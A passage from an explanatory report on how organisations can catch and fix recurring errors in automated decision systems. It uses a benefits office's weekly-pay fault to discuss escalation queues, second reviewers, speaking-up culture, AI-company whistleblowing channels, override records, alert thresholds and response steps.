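| Two seniors, each with their own queue | 10 hours | 83% | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Two seniors who share a queue | 10 hours | 83% | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| Three seniors who share a queue | 10 hours | 56% | 7 minutes |
| One senior, 10 cases | 5 hours | 83% | 2 hours 30 minutes |

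If the two seniors share a queue, the wait falls by more than half at no extra cost, because no case waits for one senior while the other is free. Adding a third senior nearly eliminates the wait, but few offices would pay for one unless the cases were urgent.

In the last row, half of the 20 cases involve the same question. Once the team leader has answered it in writing, reviewers can settle those 10 cases themselves, and one senior can handle the rest. The office should therefore read a week's escalations and count the repeated questions before it promotes anyone.

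Having only two seniors also leaves little cover for absence. If one takes a week's holiday, the other falls 40 cases behind. When both are back, they can clear only four more cases a day than arrive, so the backlog takes another 10 working days to clear. A trained deputy who covers holidays prevents this.

### When two people review the same case

Some organisations follow the four-eyes principle, under which a second person checks every decision of a certain kind, whether or not the reviewer asks for a second opinion. The EDPS describes two versions. In sequential review, the second person sees the first person's decision and confirms or challenges it. In parallel review, both decide without knowing what the other thinks. The AI Act's requirement that two people separately confirm a biometric match is closer to the parallel version.

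Most of the evidence on second checks comes from hospitals, where two nurses often check a medicine before one of them gives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and Li, 2019) reviewed 13 studies. Only three were of high quality, and one of the three linked double checks to fewer errors. NursingCenter's *Lit Review of Independent Double Checks* (2019) counts two of the three as favouring double checks. No study found that double checks reduced harm to patients. But only seven of the 13 tested whether double checks were linked to errors, and staff did not always carry out the checks, so the review is weak evidence that second checks fail.

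How nurses do the second check may explain some of the disappointing results. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, in *Double checking the administration of medicines*, define a double check as one in which two professionals check the medicine independently. *Double checking and medication administration errors* followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Where the hospital required a double check, only about 1% of doses received an independent one. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors.

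There is better evidence for parallel review. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third person or a panel settles disagreements. Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, combined earlier studies and found that double reading with arbitration detected more cancers than single reading and called fewer women back. Reviewing an AI recommendation is more like reading a mammogram than checking a syringe, because the reviewer makes a judgement about a file.

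A second person helps only if they would catch errors the first one misses. If two reviewers each catch 90% of wrong refusals and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. But if neither knows about the payday fault, both will miss the same claims. Shared incentives can cause the same problem. The EDPS cites Schikora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2010) in support of a second reviewer, but that experiment found that pairs who decided together behaved more corruptly than individuals. Two reviewers with the same target for closed files may similarly agree to work quickly.

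Parallel review of all 400 refusals would take another 17 reviewers. Limiting it to the 40 hardest claims would take another five, since those claims take 36 minutes each, or 1,440 minutes a day, and each reviewer has 288 minutes a day. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* recommends a similar approach for hospitals, arguing that a few independent checks at the most vulnerable points probably work better than many checks everywhere.

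The office must also allow for disagreements, which go to the senior staff. If the two reviewers disagreed on four of the 40 claims, the seniors would receive 24 cases a day, the most that two of them can clear. At a load of 100%, the queue has no stable average wait and tends to keep growing.

### Why people do not escalate

Reviewers may not use even a well-designed escalation route, partly because escalating slows them down. A reviewer who has to close 50 files a day loses time writing up a question, and the file stays open. The office can remove this penalty by counting an escalated case as finished work.

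Fear of blame is harder to remove. The EDPS compares reviewers with airline pilots, whose mistakes investigators have often labelled "pilot error" even when poor training, bad procedures or commercial pressure contributed. A reviewer who expects the same treatment has reason not to write down a doubt, because the note would later prove they had noticed the problem. The EDPS recommends that organisations look for the causes of a failure in the whole arrangement, including the number of alerts staff receive, and says this encourages open reporting.

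In December 1978, a United Airlines flight circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel but had not made the captain understand how urgent it was. The US accident investigators recommended assertiveness training for junior crew and a more participative style of management for captains. An office following that advice would train its reviewers to speak up and have their managers involve them more in decisions.

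Bienefeld and Grote later surveyed crew at a European airline for *Silence That May Kill* (2012) and found that they still often kept safety concerns to themselves, partly because they feared damaging relationships or being punished. To reduce the fear of punishment, the United States has NASA collect confidential safety reports, since NASA has no power to punish pilots. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within 10 days. The benefits office could apply the same principle by keeping escalations out of performance reviews.

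Training alone may achieve little. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer and colleagues (2016) tested whether a workshop on speaking up changed how practising anaesthetists behaved in a simulated operation where colleagues made questionable decisions. Those who had attended did not speak up significantly more than those who had not. Participants often named uncertainty about the problem as an obstacle. Reviewers of AI face a great deal of this uncertainty, since the system may have used information they don't have. It helps if the escalation route accepts questions as well as objections, so that a reviewer can ask why a figure looks odd without asserting that it is wrong.

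People also stop escalating when nobody replies, or when they cannot tell who has the authority to answer. Naming a recipient and setting a deadline for replies addresses both problems, provided the office publishes how often it meets the deadline.

A low number of escalations is therefore hard to interpret. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson compared hospital units and found that those with better leadership and teamwork had higher recorded rates of medication errors. This was probably because their nurses were more willing to report mistakes. If the benefits office's escalations rise after it introduces a new route, managers should not assume the reviewers have become worse.

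### Letting any worker stop the line

In Toyota's factories, any assembly worker who sees a problem can pull a cord to call a team leader, who comes at once. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station. It stops there unless they have fixed the problem and the team leader has cancelled the stop.

This arrangement deals with several of the obstacles to speaking up. The worker doesn't need to be certain or find the right person. Help comes within about a minute, and if nobody helps, the line stops. Most pulls cause little disruption because the team leader usually solves the problem before the line stops.

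The benefits office could give its reviewers a similar power over a group of claims. For example, any reviewer could put all refusals of people paid weekly on hold, and the manager would have an hour to lift or extend the hold. A false alarm would delay at most 40 claims by an hour, while a justified hold would prevent up to 12 wrong refusals that day, including those that other reviewers would have missed. The office should therefore tolerate many false alarms.

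Stopping is riskier in other settings. Switching off a tool that prioritises emergency scans could delay treatment, and halting an AI agent midway through a database change could damage the database. In these settings, the organisation has to plan and test a safe fallback before it gives every reviewer a stop button.

### Safety concerns inside AI companies

At a company that develops AI, an employee may be unable to settle a case because they disagree with their own managers. For instance, a tester may believe that a model is too dangerous to release, while the people who would normally receive the concern want to release it. Employees in this position need a way to raise the concern with someone other than their managers, and protection from retaliation.

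California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. It requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025). Employees may use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. Each month, the company must update the employee who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

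The law also bans retaliation. If an employee shows that their report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees may go directly to the state's attorney general or a federal authority.

The monthly update and the quarterly report to directors are stronger than most escalation routes, because they guarantee a reply and keep middle managers from burying a concern. But the law covers few people and few problems. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out several gaps:

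- The protection for reporting catastrophic risks extends only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear who they are.
- It leaves out contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.
- A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
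- Good faith is enough to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe", so someone could use the channel properly and still have no claim.
- The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages.

A contractor who grades a chatbot's answers and keeps seeing the same bad medical advice would fall outside the channel for two reasons. Companies' own policies can be broader. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers contractors and any good-faith concern that its products could harm customers or society. Staff can raise a safety concern in ordinary discussions, with the compliance team or through an anonymous line. The compliance team can pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee.

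Under the policy, OpenAI promises less to people who raise safety concerns than to people who report misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it sets no deadline and promises only to tell the person when the review ends, though SB 53's monthly updates would still apply to the reports it covers. The review examines whether "the right decision makers" are deciding with enough information, so an employee who thinks they decided wrongly may get an answer that does not address the objection. OpenAI's reason is that safety questions often involve honest disagreement. That is true, but this disagreement is also why people who raise concerns need to hear the reasoning.

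Anthropic separates its reporting routes by urgency and purpose, much as the benefits office does. Its *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. In December 2025 it published its policy on reporting such violations. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports went to the officer in charge of the scaling policy, or to the company's president if they concerned that officer. Anthropic (2026) has since added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This should help employees with the uncertainty that the anaesthetists described.

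Outside assessments of these policies have quickly become outdated. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored Google at 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI at 4.8, Anthropic at 4.7, Meta at 2.2 and xAI at 1.0 in November 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic issued their current policies. A policy's quality is also weak evidence of how a company treats the people who use it. Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes resignations over safety at OpenAI and disputes about contract terms that discouraged departing staff from criticising the company. It found no publicly reported retaliation at OpenAI between the institute's summer and November 2025 reviews.

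There is very little public evidence about whether anyone uses these channels or what happens afterwards. In *AI Companies*, AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, rated six companies and found that none published outcomes, such as the number of reports or how many people left after making one. Anthropic had informally given METR, which evaluates AI models, some information on use. AIWI's interviews suggest that many insiders don't know or understand their company's system, and some suspect that reporting would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. These interviewees may not be typical, and AIWI campaigns for stronger protection, but a company that disagrees could publish its own figures.

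AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at over 1,000 US companies, which found that companies with more reports faced fewer government fines and lawsuits. As with Edmondson's nurses, more reports seem to indicate a healthier organisation, although the study shows only an association.

AIWI also notes that 95% of the retaliation cases recorded by the US financial regulator involved people who had first reported internally. This is weak evidence against using internal channels, because about three-quarters of the regulator's successful whistleblowers also started there, and an employer can hardly retaliate over a report it doesn't know about. Given these figures, an employee who fears retaliation should probably use an anonymous channel and find out beforehand which protections apply to them.

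## How individual reviews reveal a recurring error

A careful reviewer who encounters the payday fault has nothing to escalate. The rule is clear, the payslips are on the file and the average comes to €1,300, so the reviewer overrides the refusal and opens the next claim. The claimant gets the money, but the office learns nothing about the fault unless someone looks at that override alongside the others.

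### Twelve errors among 17 reviewers

On a day with 12 payday errors, each of the 17 reviewers sees an average of 0.7 of them. If files reach reviewers at random, about eight reviewers will see none, six will see one and three will see two or more. Each reviewer also sees an unrelated error about every other day. Even a reviewer who catches every error overrides only one or two of 24 files, and has little reason to suspect a common cause.

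The picture changes when an analyst pools the day's reviews:

| Refusals in one day | Reviewed | Overridden | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People paid weekly | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 360 | 8 | 2.2% |
| All refusals | 400 | 20 | 5% |

If reviewers had overridden these 40 refusals at the same rate as everyone else's, there would have been about 0.9 overrides (40 × 8 ÷ 360). The probability of getting 12 by chance is less than one in a billion, so one day's records are enough to show that something is wrong with how the system treats weekly pay.

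The comparison still works if reviewers miss some errors. If they caught half of each kind, the office would see 6 overrides in 40 for people paid weekly and 4 in 360 for everyone else, and the first rate would still be 13.5 times the second. The evidence is weaker if payday errors are harder to catch than other errors, which is likely while nobody has told reviewers to count the paydays. If reviewers caught three of the 12 payday errors and seven of the other eight, the rate for people paid weekly would be only about four times as high, and the office would need several days of records to be confident.

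### What to record at each override

Pooling depends on recording what related cases have in common. The ICO asks organisations to log each override with the reason for it. The benefits office needs a little more than that:

| Record | Entry for a payday error | Who enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason from a short list | The income figure is wrong | Reviewer |
| One line of free text | Five weekly payslips, average is €1,300 | Reviewer |
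| Recommendation and final decision | Refuse; approve | Computer |
| Case features | Paid weekly, five payments, one employer | Computer |
| System version | 4.2 | Computer |

The computer should store the last three rows for confirmed refusals too. Otherwise the office would know that 12 of its 20 overrides concerned people paid weekly, but not whether those people received a tenth of the refusals or most of them.

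A list of reasons for overriding a warning is useless if reviewers can complete it without giving a reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.2 million overrides of medication warnings at two hospitals in Riyadh. For 37.7% of them, doctors selected the menu option indicating no reason. For another 43.3% they selected "physician approved override", which only restates that they overrode the warning. They typed a comment for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC". The system produced 323 warnings for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients, so doctors had little time to explain each override.

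Doctors used the options more fully in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a warning about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. They overrode the warning 742 times and chose "other" for only 81 of those. But the remaining options described what the doctor would do next, such as measuring the blood pressure again. None identified a fault in the warning, so doctors who disagreed with the recommendation had to say so in free text.

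Each option on the benefits office's list should therefore describe a problem with the recommendation:

- The income figure is wrong.
- The system ignored a document on the file.
- The system misapplied the rule.
- The claimant's circumstances have changed.
- Something else (say what).

Recording the reasons for 20 overrides a day takes the team ten minutes in total, at 30 seconds each. The office should still keep the step short, because people correct an AI less often when a correction takes extra work. The free-text field can be optional.

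Free-text comments can explain problems that the other fields only hint at. At Partners HealthCare, a US hospital group, a student researcher reviewing overridden warnings happened to notice that some of the comments were angry. Miliard, in *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*, quotes several, including "He is on beta blocker!" and "cyclosporine is eye drops!" Comments like these helped hospital staff work out why the rules behind the warnings had failed. One doctor wrote only "You are stupid", which is less helpful but may still point to a problem. Aaron, McEvoy and Ray (2019), in *Cranky comments*, found that the number of comments on a rule did not predict whether it was broken, but strongly negative comments did.

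Reading every comment takes time, but software can help sort them. In *Cranky comments*, a simple text classifier ranked rules by how suspicious they were, and 17 of the top 20 were broken. In *Why do users override alerts?*, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center used a language model to summarise 3,919 comments on eight warnings, after removing empty comments, single characters, entries such as "n/a" and anything that looked like a password.

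### A form that needs no proof

Clinicians often write override comments as if someone will act on them, but the comments usually stay in an audit file. A reviewer who suspects a recurring error therefore needs a separate form that goes to a named analyst. Partners researchers had earlier collected 68 malfunctions from US healthcare organisations, and Miliard reports that they were most often discovered through a user's report to a help desk, a safety team or the people who maintained the system. The sample includes only malfunctions that were discovered, so it can't show how many are missed by user reports.

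Aviation adopted a similar form after a crash. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts how the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976. Reporting is voluntary, and anyone involved in aviation can report an incident, however minor it seems.

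The people who report do not have to prove anything. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, the agency does not verify the reports itself, and passes information to authorities that can investigate. A benefits office can divide the work in the same way, with reviewers describing what they saw and the analyst finding out whether it is a pattern. A completed pattern flag might look like this:

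| Pattern flag | Reviewer's entry |
|---|---|
| **What keeps happening?** | The monthly income looks too high for some people with regular jobs. |
| **Where did you see it?** | Claims 20817, 20954 and 21102, all this week |
| **What do the cases have in common?** | All three are paid weekly. Two work at the same warehouse. |
| **What did the system recommend, and what did you decide?** | It recommended refusal. I approved all three. |
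| **What might be causing it? (optional)** | Perhaps the warehouse's payroll sends one payment twice. |
| **How sure are you?** | Not very |
| **Could it be affecting people now?** | Yes, they would lose the benefit. |
| **System version** | 4.2 (filled in automatically) |
| **Do you want a reply?** | Yes |

The reviewer's guess about the warehouse is wrong, but the flag is still useful because it gives the analyst three claims to open and mentions weekly pay. If the form had required a confirmed cause or a manager's approval, the reviewer would probably not have sent it. Reviewers should also be able to send a flag after a single case, or about claims where they agreed with the system.

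The analyst should use flags to decide where to look, and override records to count how often the error occurs. Flag counts can mislead because several reviewers may flag the same claim, and one who flags readily may send more flags than all the others combined. Drug regulators also receive repeat reports. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, holds over 31.2 million reports but only about 17.9 million separate cases, partly because follow-up reports count separately.

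### Searching the records for a pattern

The analyst should divide overrides by the number of cases reviewers checked. Suppose an office with only eight reviewers checks all 40 weekly-paid refusals and 152 of the other 360. It would find about 3.4 errors among those 152, or 2.2%. Dividing by all 360 would make the rate appear to be 0.9% and the gap between the groups look more than twice as large as it is.

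The analyst also needs to compare groups over the right period. Comparing each month with earlier ones would show that the rate for people paid weekly jumps from about 2% to 30% in months with five paydays, then falls back. Comparing versions also helps, because if the jump had come on the day the office installed version 4.2, the analyst would investigate that update first.

Next, the office needs a threshold for raising an alert. It could examine groups of about 40 refusals every day, and assume that each refusal in a group with no special fault has a 2.2% chance of being overridden. The binomial distribution then gives the number of false alarms over 250 working days:

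| Raise an alert at | Chance of a false alarm per group per day | False alarms a year with one group | False alarms a year with 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 overrides | 5.9% | 15 | 737 |
| 4 overrides | 1.2% | 3 | 147 |
| 5 overrides | 0.19% | 0.5 | 23 |
| 6 overrides | 0.02% | 0.06 | 3 |

A threshold of three might be tolerable for someone watching one group, but with 50 groups it would produce about three false alarms a day, and the analyst would soon stop looking at them. A threshold of six would reduce this to about three a year. The payday fault would still reach that threshold on 99% of days if reviewers caught every error. If they caught half, it would reach the threshold on 57% of days, and almost certainly at least once within a week.

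Small groups take longer to check. A group with four refusals a day can't reach six overrides in a day, so the analyst would have to pool ten days of its refusals to get 40 cases. There will also be more false alarms than the table shows if errors arrive in clusters, for instance when an employer sends a batch of badly scanned payslips.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, offer a test that does not depend on fixed daily totals. They designed it for complaints from the public about an AI system or a medical treatment, but it also suits overrides. The analyst keeps a running score for each group and updates it after every report by adding

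ln(1 + λ(*x* − β*μ*))

Here *x* is 1 if the report concerns the group and 0 if it doesn't, *μ* is the group's share of all cases, and β is the multiple of *μ* that the group's share of reports must exceed to cause concern. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly each report moves the score. In the paper it adjusts as reports arrive, but a fixed value is simpler. The test flags the group when its score reaches ln(*G*/α), where *G* is the number of groups and α is the acceptable chance of ever flagging any group wrongly.

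People paid weekly receive 10% of the benefits office's refusals. If the office sets β at 2 and λ at 1, each override in this group adds 0.59 to the score and each override outside it subtracts 0.22. With 50 groups and a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm, the threshold is 6.9. The first day brings 12 overrides in the group and eight outside it, which puts the score at about 5.3, and it passes the threshold early on the second day. If overrides arrive independently, the chance of a false alarm stays within 5% however long the office runs the test.

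Dai and colleagues tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. They tested 29 groups defined by age and sex. Men aged 18 to 29 stood out first, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and the value of β. That point fell between late February and late April 2021, before the first published analyses of such reports. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, and doctors' case reports had raised suspicion of it early that year. An office that doesn't know what kind of error to expect will have to test more groups and will usually need more reports.

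The paper also shows how to adjust for a group whose errors are more likely to be found. People paid weekly account for 60% of overrides, six times their share of refusals. Even if reviewers were twice as likely to catch an error in this group's claims as in the average claim, the group's true error rate would be at least three times the average (6 ÷ 2).

An alert identifies a group but not the cause of its errors. The groups overlap, so the warehouse in the pattern flag may trigger an alert because it pays weekly. Suppose that in one week, 3 of 10 refusals of its staff were wrong, along with 57 of 190 refusals of other people paid weekly. Both rates are 30%, so the warehouse's payroll is an unlikely cause. The analyst should then test the weekly-pay explanation on claims from the following days, because a group that stood out by luck will usually return to normal.

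Sometimes the software has not changed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 pop-up warnings at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of these had steady override numbers, and four of the eight existed to satisfy regulators, so a high count alone did not mean that something had recently broken. Overrides of one of the other three, a warning about isolating patients with infections, rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in its logic. Interviews with clinical staff pointed to several causes, including the end of universal masking for Covid-19, which the executives' dashboards could not have shown.

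### Why reviewers' impressions are a poor alarm

Reviewers may not say when a system gets worse. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested this, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. An AI helped 48 physicians classify heart sounds. As the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly.

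On Neely's figures, counting disagreements would have revealed the change better than the physicians' own reports did. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so every correct answer was a disagreement with it, and the physicians must have disagreed in at least 58% of cases. In the first block they can have disagreed in at most 29%, because they were wrong in about 19% of cases and the AI in 10%. Disagreements therefore at least doubled, but most of the physicians did not report a change.

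Some physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance, and in the last block they did worse than those who saw the AI's answer first (52% against 65%). This makes it less likely that the same arrangement would protect an office from a failing system, although payslips are easier to check than ambiguous heart sounds.

The trial tested one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most systems do. Its authors call the results initial evidence. A slower decline would probably be even harder to notice, but reviewers at work can compare notes with colleagues and may later learn that a decision was wrong.

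Reviewers should judge individual cases, and the analyst should use the records to detect changes in the AI. Asking directly tripled the number of physicians who said the AI had got worse, so asking reviewers each week whether it has got worse is worth the minute it takes. The analyst should investigate any problem they report, and check the records even if they report none.

Allegheny County's child welfare service had a similar experience with faulty risk scores years earlier. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a fault in the database queries gave it zeros in place of some information about families. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers sent 66% of cases labelled "mandatory" for investigation, but only 57% of those labelled that way by mistake. Workers also compensated for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost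 60% of those with an underestimated score for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others.

The workers were correcting many of the fault's effects, but the fault was discovered only some time after the tool went into use. Their overall override rate would not have revealed it, because they also had good reasons to override correct scores. The county might have found it sooner by recording the tool's inputs with each decision and looking for families whose history showed as zero but whom workers still chose to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that they might instead have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records.

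### Errors that never reach the records

Nobody reviews the benefits office's 600 daily approvals, so they never produce an override. In a month with four paydays, the payday fault affects approvals instead of refusals. The analyst would then see the override rate for people paid weekly return to normal, and might conclude that the fault had gone away. Hospitals have the same difficulty with warnings that should appear but don't. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that these missing warnings were particularly hard to detect, and that malfunctions of all kinds often lasted a long time.

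The only direct remedy is to check some approvals. Suppose 60 of the 600 approvals each day are for people paid weekly, and the fault makes six of those 60 wrong. Checking 20 of the 600 at random each day would find one of these errors every five days on average. Checking 20 of the 60 would find two a day on average, and would take a little over five hours at 16 minutes each. The office can therefore use a pattern in the refusals to choose which approvals to check. A small random sample is still useful for finding faults that affect only approvals.

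The records also omit errors that reviewers fail to catch. If no reviewer knew that the limit applied to average income, the reviewers would confirm all 12 wrong refusals, and the system would seem to handle weekly pay well. The EDPS warns against assuming that operators will always detect anomalies. DHInsights describes a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health* in which doctors still tended to trust an AI after seeing results that contradicted it. The office therefore needs evidence that does not come from its reviewers, such as successful appeals. It should count these by group too, although people who wrongly receive money rarely appeal.

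Inconsistent reason codes can hide an error that every reviewer catches. One reviewer might record a payday error as a wrong income figure, another as a misapplied rule and a third as "something else". If the day's 12 errors split five, four and three among these codes, none of the codes would stand out. The analyst should therefore group overrides by case features first, then use the reason codes to help explain any patterns. Having two people occasionally code the same 20 overrides and discuss any differences also helps, because a code they often use differently needs rewording.

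A fall in the number of reports is also ambiguous. Safety reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation, a US aviation body, declined during 2025. The foundation suggested that flying might have become safer or that the change was seasonal, but cautioned that employees might be taking part less (AIN, 2025). Reports to NASA stayed high that year, at about 11,000 a month, which made lower participation a more likely explanation. A benefits office that receives fewer flags can similarly check whether its override rate has fallen too.

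### What similar schemes find

Drug regulators have long searched large numbers of reports for patterns. The EudraVigilance database received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025. The European Medicines Agency reviewed in detail 1,201 potential signals, which are pieces of information about a possible side effect that deserve investigation. That year, its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, of which the agency had validated 33 and EU member states 27. Roughly one in 36 of the agency's detailed reviews therefore led to a confirmed signal, although some reviews and confirmations may belong to different years. About 85% of the 60 signals drew partly on EudraVigilance data. A benefits office should also expect that most of its leads will not be confirmed, and give the analyst time to rule them out. Its task is easier in one way, because it knows exactly how many refusals its reviewers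 checked, whereas a regulator often has to estimate how many people took a medicine.

NASA now generally receives over 10,000 aviation reports a month. Expert analysts read each one and remove anything that could identify the sender. The agency has issued over 8,150 safety alerts from more than 2.3 million reports, about one for every 280. The reports also contributed to rules such as the 1981 ban on non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the scheme has prevented. Its long survival and many imitators are some evidence that it works, but a measured fall in accidents would be stronger evidence.

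At Partners HealthCare, researchers used staff's override comments to find malfunctions in 26% of all active rules, a figure Aaron and colleagues considered a minimum. Staff were already writing these comments, so most of the work was reading them. These were fixed rules in one organisation, and other AI systems may have a very different share of faults.

The American College of Radiology (2026) calls its Assess-AI service the world's first quality registry for AI. Participating sites submit the AI's results, the radiologists' reports and some patient and image data. The College says they receive figures on how often the AI and the radiologist agreed, with comparisons to national benchmarks and similar facilities. These comparisons could help a hospital locate a fault. If disagreements rise at every site that uses a product, the product is the likely cause, but a rise at one site suggests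 a local cause, such as a scanner, setting or group of patients. Agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a radiologist who accepts the AI's mistake also raises the agreement rate.

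## What happens after a recurring error is reported

The benefits office now has a pattern flag from a reviewer and an alert showing that 30% of refusals of people paid weekly are wrong, but neither changes what the system recommends. The office still has to protect new claimants, get the fault repaired and find the people already harmed. Different staff do these jobs, some of them in other organisations, so the work can easily stall when it passes between them.

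### Who owns each step

The times below are suggestions for an office like this one.

| Step | Owner | For the payday fault | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the flag | Analyst | Replies to the reviewer and opens the three claims | One working day |
| Judge severity | Analyst and system manager | Up to 12 people a day are losing income, so it is urgent | Same day |
| Protect new cases | System manager | Takes people paid weekly out of the system | Same day |
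| Find the cause | Analyst, with the contractor or provider | Tests invented claims with four and five paydays | One week |
| Repair the system, or keep it suspended | Whoever built or configured the faulty part; the system manager accepts the repair | Changes the calculation to average income | A date agreed in writing |
| Reopen past decisions | Head of claims | Rechecks up to 2,400 refusals | Starts within two weeks |
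| Tell the reviewers | Analyst | Reports each change and updates the one-page sheet | Throughout |

Protecting the people affected comes before finding the cause, because 60 people could lose their benefit during a week spent looking for it. Severity also depends on more than the number of people affected. A fault that wrongly denies one patient treatment each week is too serious to leave until the next update, even though one that misspells 200 names a day can wait until then.

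Someone has to notice when a step stalls. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a compliance officer could monitor the communication between frontline operators and developers. In the benefits office, that officer could read the list of open flags each week and ask about any past their deadline.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has the largest AI developers divide responsibility for severe risks in a similar way, into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The same division would work in a benefits office, although the code does not apply there. The system manager would own the risk, the analyst would monitor it and a director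 would oversee both. An internal auditor would provide assurance by checking some of the closed flags, so that the manager who accepted a repair is not the only person vouching for it.

### Suspend the system, exclude a group or warn the reviewers

The system manager has three main ways to protect new claimants. To compare their costs, suppose that 60 of the 600 daily approvals are for people paid weekly. Deciding a claim by hand takes 12 minutes on average, or 16 if the claimant is paid weekly. Each reviewer has 288 minutes a day and costs €230 a day.

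| Response | Extra reviewers | Extra cost | Wrong refusals a day in a five-payday month | Wrong approvals a day in a four-payday month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the whole system | 25 | €5,750 a day | 0 | 0 |
| Exclude people paid weekly | 4 | €920 a day | 0 | 0 |
| Warn reviewers | 0 | About €50, once | About 1 | 6 |

The zeros cover only payday errors, and are right only if staff who work out average income by hand do so correctly. In the last row, reviewers are assumed to catch 90% of payday errors after the warning. The warning takes only one hour of staff time in total, for 20 reviewers to read a new sheet.

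If the office suspended the system, staff would have to decide 600 likely approvals that nobody reviews now. Without more staff, 3,000 claims would be waiting after a week, mostly from people who qualify, and that delay could do more harm than the fault.

A warning takes almost no effort, but it leaves some wrong refusals and doesn't prevent wrong approvals. Excluding the group fixes both, and it takes less work once the office understands the fault. In a five-payday month, the system approves a weekly-paid claimant only if five payments total less than €1,400, and anyone with steady pay that low qualifies. Reviewers then need to work out only the refusals by hand, which they should be doing anyway. The four extra reviewers are needed only in four-payday months, when the wrong approvals occur.

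The office should therefore warn its reviewers within the hour and, by the end of the day, exclude people who are paid weekly. Suspending everything makes sense if the office cannot pick out the affected claims in advance, or if the analyst suspects that the same fault affects other groups. If the system did not record how often people are paid, the office would have little choice but to suspend everything.

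### Finding the cause and checking the repair

Once two invented claims have reproduced the fault, the analyst must find out whether it comes from the provider's software or the contractor's setting, because that determines who repairs it. The office should save the settings, version number and logs before anyone changes anything, or it may be unable to tell later which claims the fault affected. Under the AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

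Past claims make a good test of the repair. Once reviewers have rechecked the old refusals, the analyst can run the same claims through the repaired system and compare its decisions with theirs. The test should also include approved claims from four-payday months, and claims from people whose pay varies, in case the repair works only for steady earners.

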